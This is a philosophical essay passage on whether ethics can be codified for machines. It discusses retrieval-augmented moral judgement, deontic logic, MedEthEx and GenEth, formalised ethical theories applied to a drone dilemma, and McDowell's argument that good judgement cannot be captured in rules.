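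Checking whether a system finds what a board cited is also easier than checking whether looking things up leads to better verdicts. Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, tested the latter by giving language models short moral rules, such as that people should consult their partners about major decisions. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the question. The test used 1,466 stories from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral conflicts posted on an internet forum, with the readers' verdicts as the answer key.

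The method first uses a language model to summarise each story and rule as a situation and a behaviour. A second model converts these summaries into lists of numbers, and the system retrieves the rules whose numbers are closest to the story's. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, then judged the stories with and without the retrieved rules.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Agreement with the answer key |
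|---|---|
| The story alone | 70.7% |
| Five retrieved rules, from a collection written for these stories | 78.0% |
| The rule written for that particular story | 86.2% |
| One retrieved rule, from a separate collection | 66.4% |
| Ten retrieved rules, from a separate collection | 72.0% |

The gain of about seven points with five rules overstates the likely benefit in practice, because another language model had written one rule for each test story, so the collection always included a rule that fit. The separate collection, 2,000 rules based on other forum stories, is closer to what a system would have in practice. Ten of those rules improved GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the forum by only 1.3 points, and a single rule reduced it. Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse without rules, gained about eight points from ten, so models much stronger than GPT-4o-mini might gain very little. Even with the rule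 written for the story, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the forum about one time in seven, so a system that finds a suitable rule can still misapply it.

Retrieval helped much more with etiquette in different cultures. On a second set of 1,818 examples, adding one retrieved rule raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 80.1% to 95.3%. Han and colleagues attribute such gains to more accurate retrieval and more explicit links between the stories and the rules. Retrieval may also help because questions about local manners often depend on facts that the model lacks and a document can supply.

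The similarity problem reappears when the language model summarizes a story, because it has to leave out details that don't matter morally. In one story, a man whose girlfriend has distrusted him for years notices what looks like a photo of her with another man. He asks to see it, and decides he has had enough. The rule written for this story was about ending a relationship with someone who persistently refuses to trust you. But the model's summary kept the request to see the photo, and the system retrieved a rule about respecting a partner's boundaries, which gave taking intimate photos of an ex as an example of betrayal. To find the right rule, the system needed a summary that focused on the years of distrust rather than the photo.

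## Writing ethics as rules a machine can apply

One remedy for misapplied rules is to write the rules so exactly that applying them requires only logic. MYCIN's programmers did this for the treatment of infections, and several groups have since tried it for ethics. If they succeed, they will establish the codification claim, at least for the cases their rules cover.

### How a rule-based system reaches a verdict

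A rule-based system keeps a list of facts and a list of if-then rules. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, mention two rules that a self-driving car might have:

- On a motorway, drive at 80 km/h or more.
- On black ice, drive at 30 km/h or less.

Suppose the car's sensors report a motorway and black ice. The program compares the conditions of each rule with the facts and finds that both rules apply. It cannot follow both, so it might use a fixed ranking of the rules or select the one with the more specific conditions. If the ranking puts ice first, the program adds to its list of facts that the car should slow to 30 km/h. The new fact may trigger another rule, such as one for switching on the hazard lights when the car is much slower than the traffic. The program repeats the matching until no rule adds anything new.

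Each step is mechanical once people supply the rules, the ranking and the facts. The program can print the rules it used, so anyone who doubts the verdict can check how the program reached it.

### Deontic logic and conflicting rules

Logicians write such rules in deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed in its modern form in 1951. It adds three operators to ordinary logic. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. O can define the other two, because an act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden:

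F*p* = O(not *p*)

P*p* = not O(not *p*)

Standard deontic logic also assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Let *p* stand for "the car goes at 80 km/h or more". A car that obeys the ice rule cannot be doing 80, so the argument runs:

1. If the car is on a motorway, then O*p*.
2. If the car is on black ice, then O(not *p*).
3. The car is on a motorway and on black ice.
4. Therefore O*p*, from 1 and 3.
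5. Therefore O(not *p*), from 2 and 3.

Once the road freezes, the two rules make driving at 80 both obligatory and forbidden. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could then prove that the car must drive into a wall. Each rule is sensible on its own, so a programmer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The programmer could add "unless there is ice" to the motorway rule. Non-monotonic logics handle exceptions more generally by letting a program withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used them to reconcile "do not lie" with "do not let anyone be harmed", which would allow Josh to lie to the murderer who wants his next victim's address. Bonnemains and colleagues object that somebody has to write in every exception. They also doubt that ranking the rules can settle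 a true dilemma, in which every available decision overrides some moral principle.

### Ross's prima facie duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross had treated conflicts between duties differently in 1930. He thought ordinary moral rules describe *prima facie* duties, which a stronger duty can override. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and pass an injured stranger on the way, you have a duty to keep the promise and a duty to help. The stronger one determines what you ought to do. In the notation of deontic logic, only this final verdict takes the operator O, so the duties can conflict without a contradiction.

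Ross listed seven duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and develop one's own talents. He gave no procedure for deciding which duty is strongest in a particular case. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) quotes his view that moral philosophers should start from what "thoughtful and well-educated people" believe, much as scientists start from what they observe. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that people who rely on intuition can justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring the duty that supports it the most important. They try to supply the procedure that Ross did not give.

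### MedEthEx

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had begun by programming Bentham's calculation. Their program Jeremy multiplied a rough score for each person's pleasure or displeasure by its likelihood and added up the results. They moved on because an action can get the highest total even if it violates one person's rights for the benefit of others.

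MedEthEx, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson built with Chris Armen, handles one kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment a health worker has recommended, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores each option on three duties.

| Duty | Trying again | Accepting the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 0, +1 or +2, depending on the harm it would prevent | 0, −1 or −2 |
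| Doing good | 0, +1 or +2, depending on the improvement in the patient's life | 0, −1 or −2 |
| Respecting autonomy | −1 | +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous, +1 if not |

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases.

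The program learned from four of these cases. In one, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him and refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his refusal scored −2 for avoiding harm and +2 for autonomy, and the correct answer was to accept. The project took its answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from its own ethicist.

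MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that fits all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. According to Hooker and Kim, the resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Under this rule, the worker should challenge the refusal in seven of the 18 cases and accept it in the other 11, including all nine where the refusal is fully autonomous.

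A trainee could learn this rule in a minute, and Ross's theory does not contain it. This supports the codification claim, but only for one dilemma. Anderson and Anderson claimed to have shown that a machine can find an ethical principle in examples "at least in a limited domain".

Adding up weighted scores could not have produced the same verdicts. Suppose that no benefit is at stake, and let *H* be the weight on avoiding harm and *A* the weight on autonomy. If a refusal is not fully autonomous and risks some harm, trying again scores 2 points better on harm (+1 against −1) and 2 points worse on autonomy (−1 against +1). Trying again should get the higher total, so *H* must be greater than *A*. If a refusal is fully autonomous and risks severe harm, trying again scores 4 points better on harm and 3 points worse on autonomy. Accepting the refusal should get the higher total, so 4*H* must be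 less than 3*A*, which makes *H* less than *A*. No pair of weights meets both conditions. This result depends partly on the scale, because suitable weights would exist if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2.

### GenEth

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that builds the list in conversation with an ethicist. The paper's main example is a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. The ethicist enters a case, scores each act on the features that matter and names the better act. The program then subtracts the worse act's scores from the better act's.

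GenEth begins with a principle so general that under it every act is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle gives no wrong answers. In the first case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not intervene. Intervening scores 2 points lower than not intervening on respect for the driver's autonomy, and the same on every other duty. The program learns to prefer an act unless it is 2 points worse for autonomy.

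The second case does not fit that principle. The driver is drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over even though taking over scores 2 points worse for autonomy. The program therefore tightens the first clause and adds an alternative clause, under which an act is preferable if it does better at staying in lane. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a further difference or use a finer scale.

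After six cases, the principle had five alternative clauses. One act is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at preventing a collision.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is not much worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is not much worse for staying in lane, the driver's autonomy, the speed limit or preventing imminent harm.

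"Much worse" means worse by 2 points or more. The fourth clause lets the car restrain an ordinary speeding driver but not one rushing a passenger to hospital.

The principle fits all six cases but contradicts itself on others. Suppose the car can avoid a collision only by taking control and swerving out of its lane. Under the principle, taking control is preferable to leaving the driver in control because it prevents a collision, but the reverse also holds because leaving the driver in control keeps the car in its lane. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything, and expect more cases to refine the principle. An ethicist could easily add the swerve case, but only after thinking of it.

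A test of GenEth compared the program's answers to 28 multiple-choice questions with those of five ethicists. The questions came from four areas, including search and rescue and reminding patients to take their medicine. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, where agreement shows that other ethicists shared the verdicts the program had learned, but not that it could extend them to new cases. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. The ethicists disagreed with it most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for.

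Hooker and Kim, of Carnegie Mellon University, object to learning from ethicists' intuitions at all. Experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim think ethicists are no more reliable than anyone else. A principle that fits ethicists' verdicts will therefore include their mistakes.

They also object to scoring autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence that sends a manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts for 1 point, the violation of her autonomy must count for at least 10,001 to outweigh the total, but with a single shareholder it need only count for 2. This is a serious problem for a program that adds up scores. But the rule that MedEthEx learned doesn't add them up, and under it no benefit would justify pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous.

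### Three ethical theories and a drone

The Andersons' programs learned principles from verdicts. Bonnemains and colleagues instead wrote three existing theories in logic to see what verdicts followed. Their program lists the relevant facts, works out how each decision would change them, and rates the decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

The utilitarian model compares the good and bad effects of each decision. The deontological model assesses only whether a decision is good, neutral or bad in itself. The third model applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle rooted in Aquinas about when people may cause harm as a side effect. A decision passes if it is not bad in itself, no bad effect is the means to a good one, and the bad effects are proportionate to the good ones.

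The researchers tested the models on the case of a military drone whose mission is to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed. Or it can carry on to the launcher and let the civilians come to harm.

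| Model | Block the missile | Carry on to the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the model weighs several effects together |

Without the ranking of people above goods, the utilitarian model can't compare the two decisions and returns "undetermined" for both. The double-effect model rejects blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues note that this rules out any self-sacrifice, even though people might well expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life.

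The last entry in the table depends on the definition of proportionality. The researchers assumed that harm to the civilians was proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each harm needs only one benefit to justify it, carrying on is acceptable, but if each benefit must be big enough to justify some harm, carrying on is unacceptable, because saving the drone is too small a benefit. Under the second definition, adding a minor benefit to an acceptable decision can make it unacceptable, which is not what defenders of the doctrine have in mind.

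Even with the logic, the researchers had to use their own judgement to decide that people outrank goods, that neither decision is bad in itself, and which harms are proportionate to which benefits. They say this openly, and count it as a merit that the method shows exactly where such choices enter.

### The case for automating ethics step by step

None of these programs comes close to a general moral judge, but early programs in other fields were just as limited. Nallur, Lloyd and Pearson (2021), in *Automation*, argue that computers now do many things that people once thought too abstract for them, and that programmers achieved this by automating the simplest possible step and building on it.

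Nallur and colleagues' first example is software engineering. In the 1980s, many programmers thought of good code as an art and seldom tested it systematically. Then tools that automatically checked small pieces of a program against stated results made such testing routine. Other tools took over the simpler parts of reviewing a colleague's code, leaving people to concentrate on the hardest bugs. In mathematics, early theorem provers worked inefficiently through symbols, but by 1996 a program had proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. Conversational programs progressed from Eliza, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords, to GPT-3. Nallur and colleagues know of no physical or informational limit that would prevent similar progress in automating the ethical evaluation of actions. They suggest starting with a simple task, such as checking whether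 bias has been removed from a dataset.

Progress since 2021 has strengthened their examples. But a software test has a stated correct result, and checking a formal proof is mechanical, so programmers could tell at each step whether the last one had worked. The argument carries over to ethics only if ethical evaluation also breaks down into parts that people can check objectively. Conversation is a closer parallel to ethics because it has no such test, but machines became good at it by learning from huge numbers of examples, not by following rules that people had written. This favours the matching claim more than the codification claim.

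Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who develop logic-based AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, think much of the work is already done. They explain their method in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, a joint paper by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues. Engineers choose an ethical theory and a code of conduct and write them in formal logic. They add a theorem prover that can derive what the machine ought to do, build this into the operating system so that no other software can bypass it, and install the whole system in a robot. Every action is then the conclusion of a proof or formal argument, and a separate program can check each step.

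Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe robots in a freight yard that follow the doctrine of double effect. One robot detects a runaway train about to smash five others and diverts it towards a single robot. The two researchers say companies could build such a system today, although no algorithm can answer every question in logics as expressive as theirs.

They guarantee that the robot will follow the ethical theory its engineers have chosen, but not that the choice is correct. After formalizing the main ethical theories, they report that, as far as they can tell, any two are inconsistent with each other, and they do not yet have a solution to recommend.

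### "No vehicles in the park"

Even with the right theory, a program needs to know which facts its rules apply to. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester and a co-author of the same paper, describes a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids it to intend any harm. In an emergency at night, it should turn on the lights so that the family can get out. But lights use electricity, and its designers may have listed consuming resources as a harm. The home could then leave the family in the dark without making an error in logic. To prevent this, the designers must specify either that using electricity here is not a harm or that the home does not intend it.

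The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the general problem in 1958, using a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Examining a roller skate more closely will not settle whether it is a vehicle, so somebody has to decide. Hart called this feature of rules their *open texture*. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. A working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is certainly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule may not have meant to keep it out.

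Words like "harm" and "consent" have open texture too. A surgeon who leaves a small scar has injured the patient, but many people would not call the scar a harm if the operation saved her life. A patient who signs a form while in great pain may or may not have consented. A program could have a further rule for such cases, but the words in that rule would need interpreting as well. In MedEthEx, the health worker does the interpreting by answering questions that determine the scores, and only then does the program apply its logic.

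### Letting a classifier supply the facts

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into categories, could do the interpreting instead. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson propose such a system in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021). The system uses an ethical principle written in logic to generate a "test proposition" for each plan of action, then uses machine learning to assess whether the proposition is true.

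One of Hooker and Kim's principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons did the same thing. They apply it to a man who plans to steal a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. The test proposition is that he could still get away with it if everyone in his position stole a watch. This is false, because shops would lock their watches away. A program could learn this from evidence about how shops respond to theft, without anyone telling it that stealing is wrong.

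The result still depends on how someone describes the plan. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss. If his plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time, it fails the test, because the city would crack down once every driver did it. A plan that covers only meetings with his boss in heavy traffic would pass, because those rarely happen. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true to the driver's reasons, but the program then has to find out what those reasons are.

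Kim and colleagues want machine learning to do "none of the normative work". This is feasible when the test is a prediction about shops, but much less so when it depends on a word like "autonomous". MedEthEx allows nine combinations of harm and benefit, and in seven of them the verdict depends entirely on whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. A classifier that answered this question would in effect decide those cases. The question is partly moral, because the patient must understand the situation well *enough* and be *sufficiently* free of pressure, and the classifier would learn how much is enough from the people who labelled its examples. Anyone using such a system to defend the codification claim would have to show that people can also state the classifier's part as principles.

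Language models make this kind of system easier to build. ProEthica already uses one to sort engineering opinions into roles, principles and actions, and a similar model could read a nurse's notes and fill in MedEthEx's scores. The rules would still prevent the system from challenging any refusal it had classified as fully autonomous, and they would help a doctor who disagreed with a verdict see whether the problem was the rule or a score. But they could not explain a disputed score, because the reasons for it would lie somewhere in the model's parameters.

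## The argument that no set of rules captures good judgement

Every program in the previous section left something for a person to judge, such as whether a patient understood enough or whether using electricity counted as a harm. Many philosophers who follow Aristotle think this will always happen. They hold that no finite set of principles yields every verdict that a person with good judgement would reach. This view, called *uncodifiability*, denies the codification claim.

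### Aristotle and Kant on applying rules

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warned readers not to expect more exactness than a subject allows. He thought it as foolish to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. He held that general statements about conduct are true only for the most part. Wealth and courage usually benefit people, but wealth has ruined some and courage has killed others.

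Aristotle observed that legislators have to write laws in general terms, which will eventually handle some case badly. He thought the judge should then decide as the legislator would have if he had known about the case. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. He also noticed that young people can be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular situations, which takes years to acquire.

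Immanuel Kant made a point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that applies even to a rule with no exceptions, so a defender of rules cannot answer it by lengthening the list of exceptions. To use a rule, a person has to decide whether the case in front of her falls under it. If she uses a second rule to decide that, she has to judge whether the second rule applies, and so on without end, unless at some stage she judges without a rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught. A doctor may know the rules of medicine well enough to lecture on them and still fail to see that one of them applies to his patient.

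Kant was writing about judgement in general, and he thought that morality rests on a universal principle. His regress argument shows that people need more than rules to apply rules, but it leaves open whether the rules of ethics can be stated.

### McDowell's argument

The best-known modern argument for that stronger conclusion comes from McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*. John McDowell, a British philosopher, begins with a kind person. She can be relied on to notice when a situation calls for kindness, and what she notices is her reason for acting. A lioness defending her cubs acts on instinct, but the kind person knows something. It is natural to ask what she knows, and the tempting answer is a general principle. Each of her judgements would then be the conclusion of a short deduction, which philosophers call a practical syllogism:

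- Major premise: people should comfort their friends when they are in trouble.
- Minor premise: my friend is in trouble, and I could comfort him.
- Conclusion: I should comfort him.

A computer could perform this deduction instantly. McDowell's claim is that nobody can write a major premise that would give the right conclusion every time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A virtuous person's judgements about what to do are reliably right, and she reaches them by using reason.
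2. However carefully people draw up a code to capture such judgements, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, even though they have not changed their minds about how to live.
3. People tend to assume that a judgement is an exercise of reason only if someone could deduce it from a universal principle.
4. That assumption misdescribes even the continuing of a number series, which depends on shared human responses as well as on a rule.
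5. So a judgement about a hard case can be correct even if nobody can prove it from a principle.
6. The virtuous person's judgements are therefore exercises of reason, although no set of principles captures her view of how to live.

*Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025), a chapter in the collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the assumption about deduction is tempting. Acting rationally means acting consistently towards a goal, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep doing the same thing without following something like a rule.

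McDowell attacks the assumption with an example from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher could give him a further rule for interpreting the first one, but the pupil might misread that too.

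McDowell argues that we are confident most pupils will write 1002 because people share a great deal of training, interests and natural reactions, including a sense of what is similar to what. Wittgenstein called this shared background a "form of life". McDowell rejects the explanation that the pupils have grasped the rule and that it now works in their minds as a mechanism. Our only evidence for the mechanism is the numbers they have written so far, so supposing that it exists adds nothing to our confidence.

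McDowell argues that a judgement can be real reasoning even when it rests on appreciating the particular case and not on applying a rule. Hard cases seem to make trouble for this view. Suppose two nurses disagree about whether it would be cruel to tell a dying man that his son has refused to visit. They agree on the facts, their arguments run out, and one of them says, "But don't you see?" Someone who believes that all reasoning is deduction will say that either she could in principle prove her point by stating the exact conditions under which an act is cruel, or there is no correct answer and she is only deciding what to call cruel. McDowell rejects both options because they leave out reasoning that rests on appreciating the particular case. He thinks arithmetic rests on the same kind of appreciation, though less visibly.

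McDowell also denies that a virtuous person weighs reasons against each other. Suppose her friend needs comforting on the night of a party she was looking forward to. She sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the party stops being a reason at all, rather than a reason with a lower score. McDowell calls this *silencing*. It counts against programs that add up scores, but a rule can imitate it, as MedEthEx's rule does when a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous. However, that rule covers only one kind of dilemma, and McDowell claims that nobody could set such priorities in advance for every situation.

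### Whether every code fails somewhere

McDowell uses Wittgenstein to answer the objection that judgement without principles could not be rational. The evidence that good judgement lacks such principles has to come from step 2, the claim that every code will handle some case badly. McDowell hardly argues for this claim. He says that codification should seem quite implausible to "an unprejudiced eye".

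Many codes have failed. Han and Koch saw that New York's 48-hour checks suited Covid-19 patients badly, without having changed their minds about saving lives. *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (Seo and Thorson, 2022) retells a story by the playwright Jean Kerr, who told her young sons before a dinner party to keep out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. She had not thought to forbid eating the daisies on the dining table, which the boys then ate. Someone could repair the first code by allowing more time and the second by adding a rule about flowers, but McDowell's argument requires that such repairs never end.

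*Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (Graff, 2024) reports a reason from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for thinking that no set of rules captures good judgement. A rule has to refer to features that can recur, but some morally important features are unique, such as the history two friends share. This argument is not decisive, because a rule can cover unique things under a general description. For example, "Pay back what you owe" covers every debt, though no two debts have the same history.

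Graff's better example is a healthcare robot that has to decide whether to tell an elderly man's family that he is refusing his medicine. The right answer depends partly on how his relatives treat him, so the robot's designers might tell it to alert relatives who are "appropriately concerned". The robot then needs rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through how often they visit, their tone of voice and countless other things. This is Kant's regress, with the added difficulty that the general words are moral ones and have what Hart called open texture. The example gives some support to the claim that the rules will always need further repair, at least in codes about personal relationships.

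R. Jay Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, questions the word "mechanically". He argues that someone can believe in moral principles without thinking that people apply them mechanically. Kant's principle may require you to be helpful, but you still need perception and imagination to see what would help a particular person in a particular culture. If Wallace is right, people may be able to state the principles of ethics and apply them with judgement, and McDowell's objection does not defeat the codification claim. But this is little help to a programmer, who has to supply the judgement as well as the principles.

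### What the argument implies about arithmetic

If Wittgenstein's example proved that no rules could capture ethics, it would prove the same about addition. Yet people can state the rules of addition exactly, and a calculator can apply them. McDowell accepts that arithmetic depends on shared responses just as ethics does, but he recognises that mathematics has no hard cases, whereas people only partly share their moral responses. The point about rule-following therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish what machines can do from what they can't.

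A calculator avoids Kant's regress because it doesn't interpret its instructions. Its circuits determine the next step, but not whether that step is right. When a computer that stores whole numbers in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, counts up in twos, it typically goes from 32,766 to −32,768. The circuits have worked as designed. We call the result an error because we know what people mean by "add 2". To say that a machine has gone wrong, in arithmetic or in ethics, we have to appeal to a standard outside the machine.

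Wallace also objects that McDowell often writes as if philosophers look for moral principles in order to justify morality to people who stand outside it. Wittgenstein's example does count against that aim, but many of these philosophers have a different one. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for instance, proposes that moral people try to act in ways they could justify to others on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Wallace takes this as an interpretation of how moral people already reason. To refute it, a critic would have to find faults in it and offer a better interpretation, rather than just raise general doubts about rules.

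### Rules drawn from the virtues

Someone who rejects a complete code can still accept some rules. The virtue ethicist Rosalind Hursthouse argues that the virtues and vices supply rules, such as "Be honest" and "Don't be greedy", which she calls v-rules. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a similar view that every character trait has a principle that expresses it.

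Anyone can state a list of v-rules, such as "Be kind", so in one sense Hursthouse has codified virtue. But a person needs some honesty and kindness to see what the rules require. The rules can also seem to conflict, as when a grieving woman asks whether her father mentioned her before he died, and he did not. Hursthouse accepts that people need judgement to know when and how to apply moral rules. A program containing the rule "Be kind" would also need a way to tell which acts are kind, which is the hard part to write.

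Absolute prohibitions look more promising for a programmer. In *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, Jeremy Reid argues that virtue ethicists should accept rules with no exceptions against acts that nobody can do virtuously. Aristotle wrote that the names of some acts, including adultery, theft and homicide, already imply wickedness, so there is no right way or time to do them. Cicero thought a wise man would refuse to do certain things even to save his country. Reid's test is whether we need to ask why somebody did an act before we condemn it. We don't need to ask when we hear that someone abused a child, but when we hear that forty people have died in a village, we want to know whether it was an accident, negligence or an attack.

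Reid's list of prohibited acts includes genocide, fabricating evidence and jumping queues. The prohibition on jumping queues seems to fail his own test, since a woman who pushes to the front may be trying to get help for a child who can't breathe. But the prohibitions on genocide and child abuse are very plausible, and a machine that never did such things would be better than one that sometimes did. McDowell can accept them too, although he follows Aristotle in saying that the best generalizations hold only for the most part. A few rules without exceptions would identify some acts as always wrong but leave most decisions open. Reid himself says that following rules is necessary for virtue but not sufficient.

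### How much depends on McDowell's idea of virtue

In McDowell's view, a genuine virtue never leads to a wrong act. A kind person must therefore be able to tell when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so she must also be fair. By the same reasoning, she needs every other virtue. A complete set of rules for kindness would then have to be a complete set of rules for acting well, which nobody has written.

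On a less demanding conception of virtue, kindness could simply be proper attention to people's feelings. It would give a reason that fairness can outweigh, as one of Ross's duties can outweigh another. People could then state what each virtue requires, and only the settling of conflicts between virtues would resist codification. That still leaves a lot uncodified, because Ross had no procedure for settling conflicts either. But codification becomes a matter of degree, and people may be able to state complete rules for a narrow range of conflicts, like MedEthEx's.

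McDowell's question, "How should one live?", is also much broader than the question of whether an act is right. Wallace agrees that probably no formula could determine what a good life would be for a particular person. But moral principles may do no more than limit how she pursues it. A rule might therefore settle whether a student should forge her diploma, even though no rule can settle whether she should become a clarinettist.

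It is also unclear what would replace principles. Wallace thinks the best interpretation of McDowell is that a virtuous person resembles a wine connoisseur. The connoisseur can give reasons for each verdict, but the reasons are specific to the case, and no general rule determines which wines are good. The standard is set by agreement among connoisseurs. Wallace points out that this works only if they mostly agree, and that in modern societies thoughtful people disagree widely about what morality requires. Relying on agreement within smaller communities would make virtue a specialised taste, with no obvious claim on anyone outside the group. Someone building a machine faces the same problem when choosing whose verdicts it should match.

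### Uncodifiable does not mean uncomputable

Groff and Symons (2023) say that Aristotle's notion of full virtue resists "a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment". Even if they are right, and McDowell is right that no set of principles captures good judgement, it does not follow that no algorithm could match a virtuous person's verdicts.

The claim that good judgement cannot be codified concerns principles that people could state and apply. An algorithm can be far too long for people to state or apply, like the imaginary neural network that always agreed with the hospital's best triage nurse.

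Face recognition is a real example of a skill that people cannot codify but machines can perform. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd, but we cannot state a rule that would let a stranger do it. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, whom Graff discusses, compared moral judgement to recognising somebody we know. He meant that a good judge often sees what matters without explicit reasoning. The comparison may well be right, but phones now recognise their owners' faces using patterns learned from examples.

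McDowell's text is consistent with this. He argues against the idea of a *psychological* mechanism that consists in grasping a rule. In a passing remark, he allows that scientists might have good reason to predict how a person will continue a series from a *physiological* mechanism in her body. If a computer could simulate that mechanism closely enough, some algorithm would give her answers. He adds that the physiological prediction would leave something out. We can imagine a person who writes 1002 and 1004 as expected, but feels that mere habit has taken over and that she is no longer going on in the same way. This objection concerns the constitution claim and does not count against matching.

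Seo and Thorson illustrate the gap with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning system on 26 September 1983. The computers reported five missiles on their way from the United States, and his orders were to pass on such reports immediately. But the alert had cleared 28 or 29 levels of checks, which seemed suspiciously fast to him, and the satellite radar operators had seen nothing. He reported a malfunction instead, and was convinced he was right only after about 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Seo and Thorson assume that human reasoning is computational, so they think some set of rules must exist that would have produced Petrov's decision. They then ask how a programmer could have identified those rules beforehand, which the assumption doesn't explain even if it is correct.

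Some researchers have therefore tried to build virtue into machines without writing it as rules. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) proposes asking how to build a machine whose constitution leads it to act well in any situation, rather than which algorithm picks the right action. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that several researchers have paired virtue ethics with neural networks because both emphasise learning. A machine that learned virtue would still be running an algorithm, though not one that its makers had written as moral principles.

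### Knowing whether a machine will go on correctly

Graff accepts that a trained network might do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but he objects that we could not know this in advance. Suppose designers train the healthcare robot to stop a forgetful patient from ordering food containing gluten, which would make him ill. If every loaf in its training examples contains gluten, the robot may learn to stop him from buying anything that looks like bread, and nobody will notice until a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves. Like the pupil who reaches 1000, the robot has behaved in a way that fits two rules, only one of which its designers wanted.

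The designers could test the robot on gluten-free bread, but they would have to think of it first. Wider testing reduces the risk of such surprises without removing it. Graff admits that people carry the same risk, since a nurse with a perfect record may make a terrible decision tomorrow. But he thinks we have more ways to assess the nurse. We can ask for her reasons, point out a mistake, ask her to imagine being the patient, and see from her response whether she has understood. Graff says nobody can do this with a neural network.

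That is true of a network that only prints a label, but people can put all these requests to a language model and often get a sensible reply. Such a reply is some evidence that the model has picked up the intended point. It is weaker evidence than the nurse's reply would be, because the model has learned from human writing how people reply when they understand, and may produce such a reply without acting differently next time.

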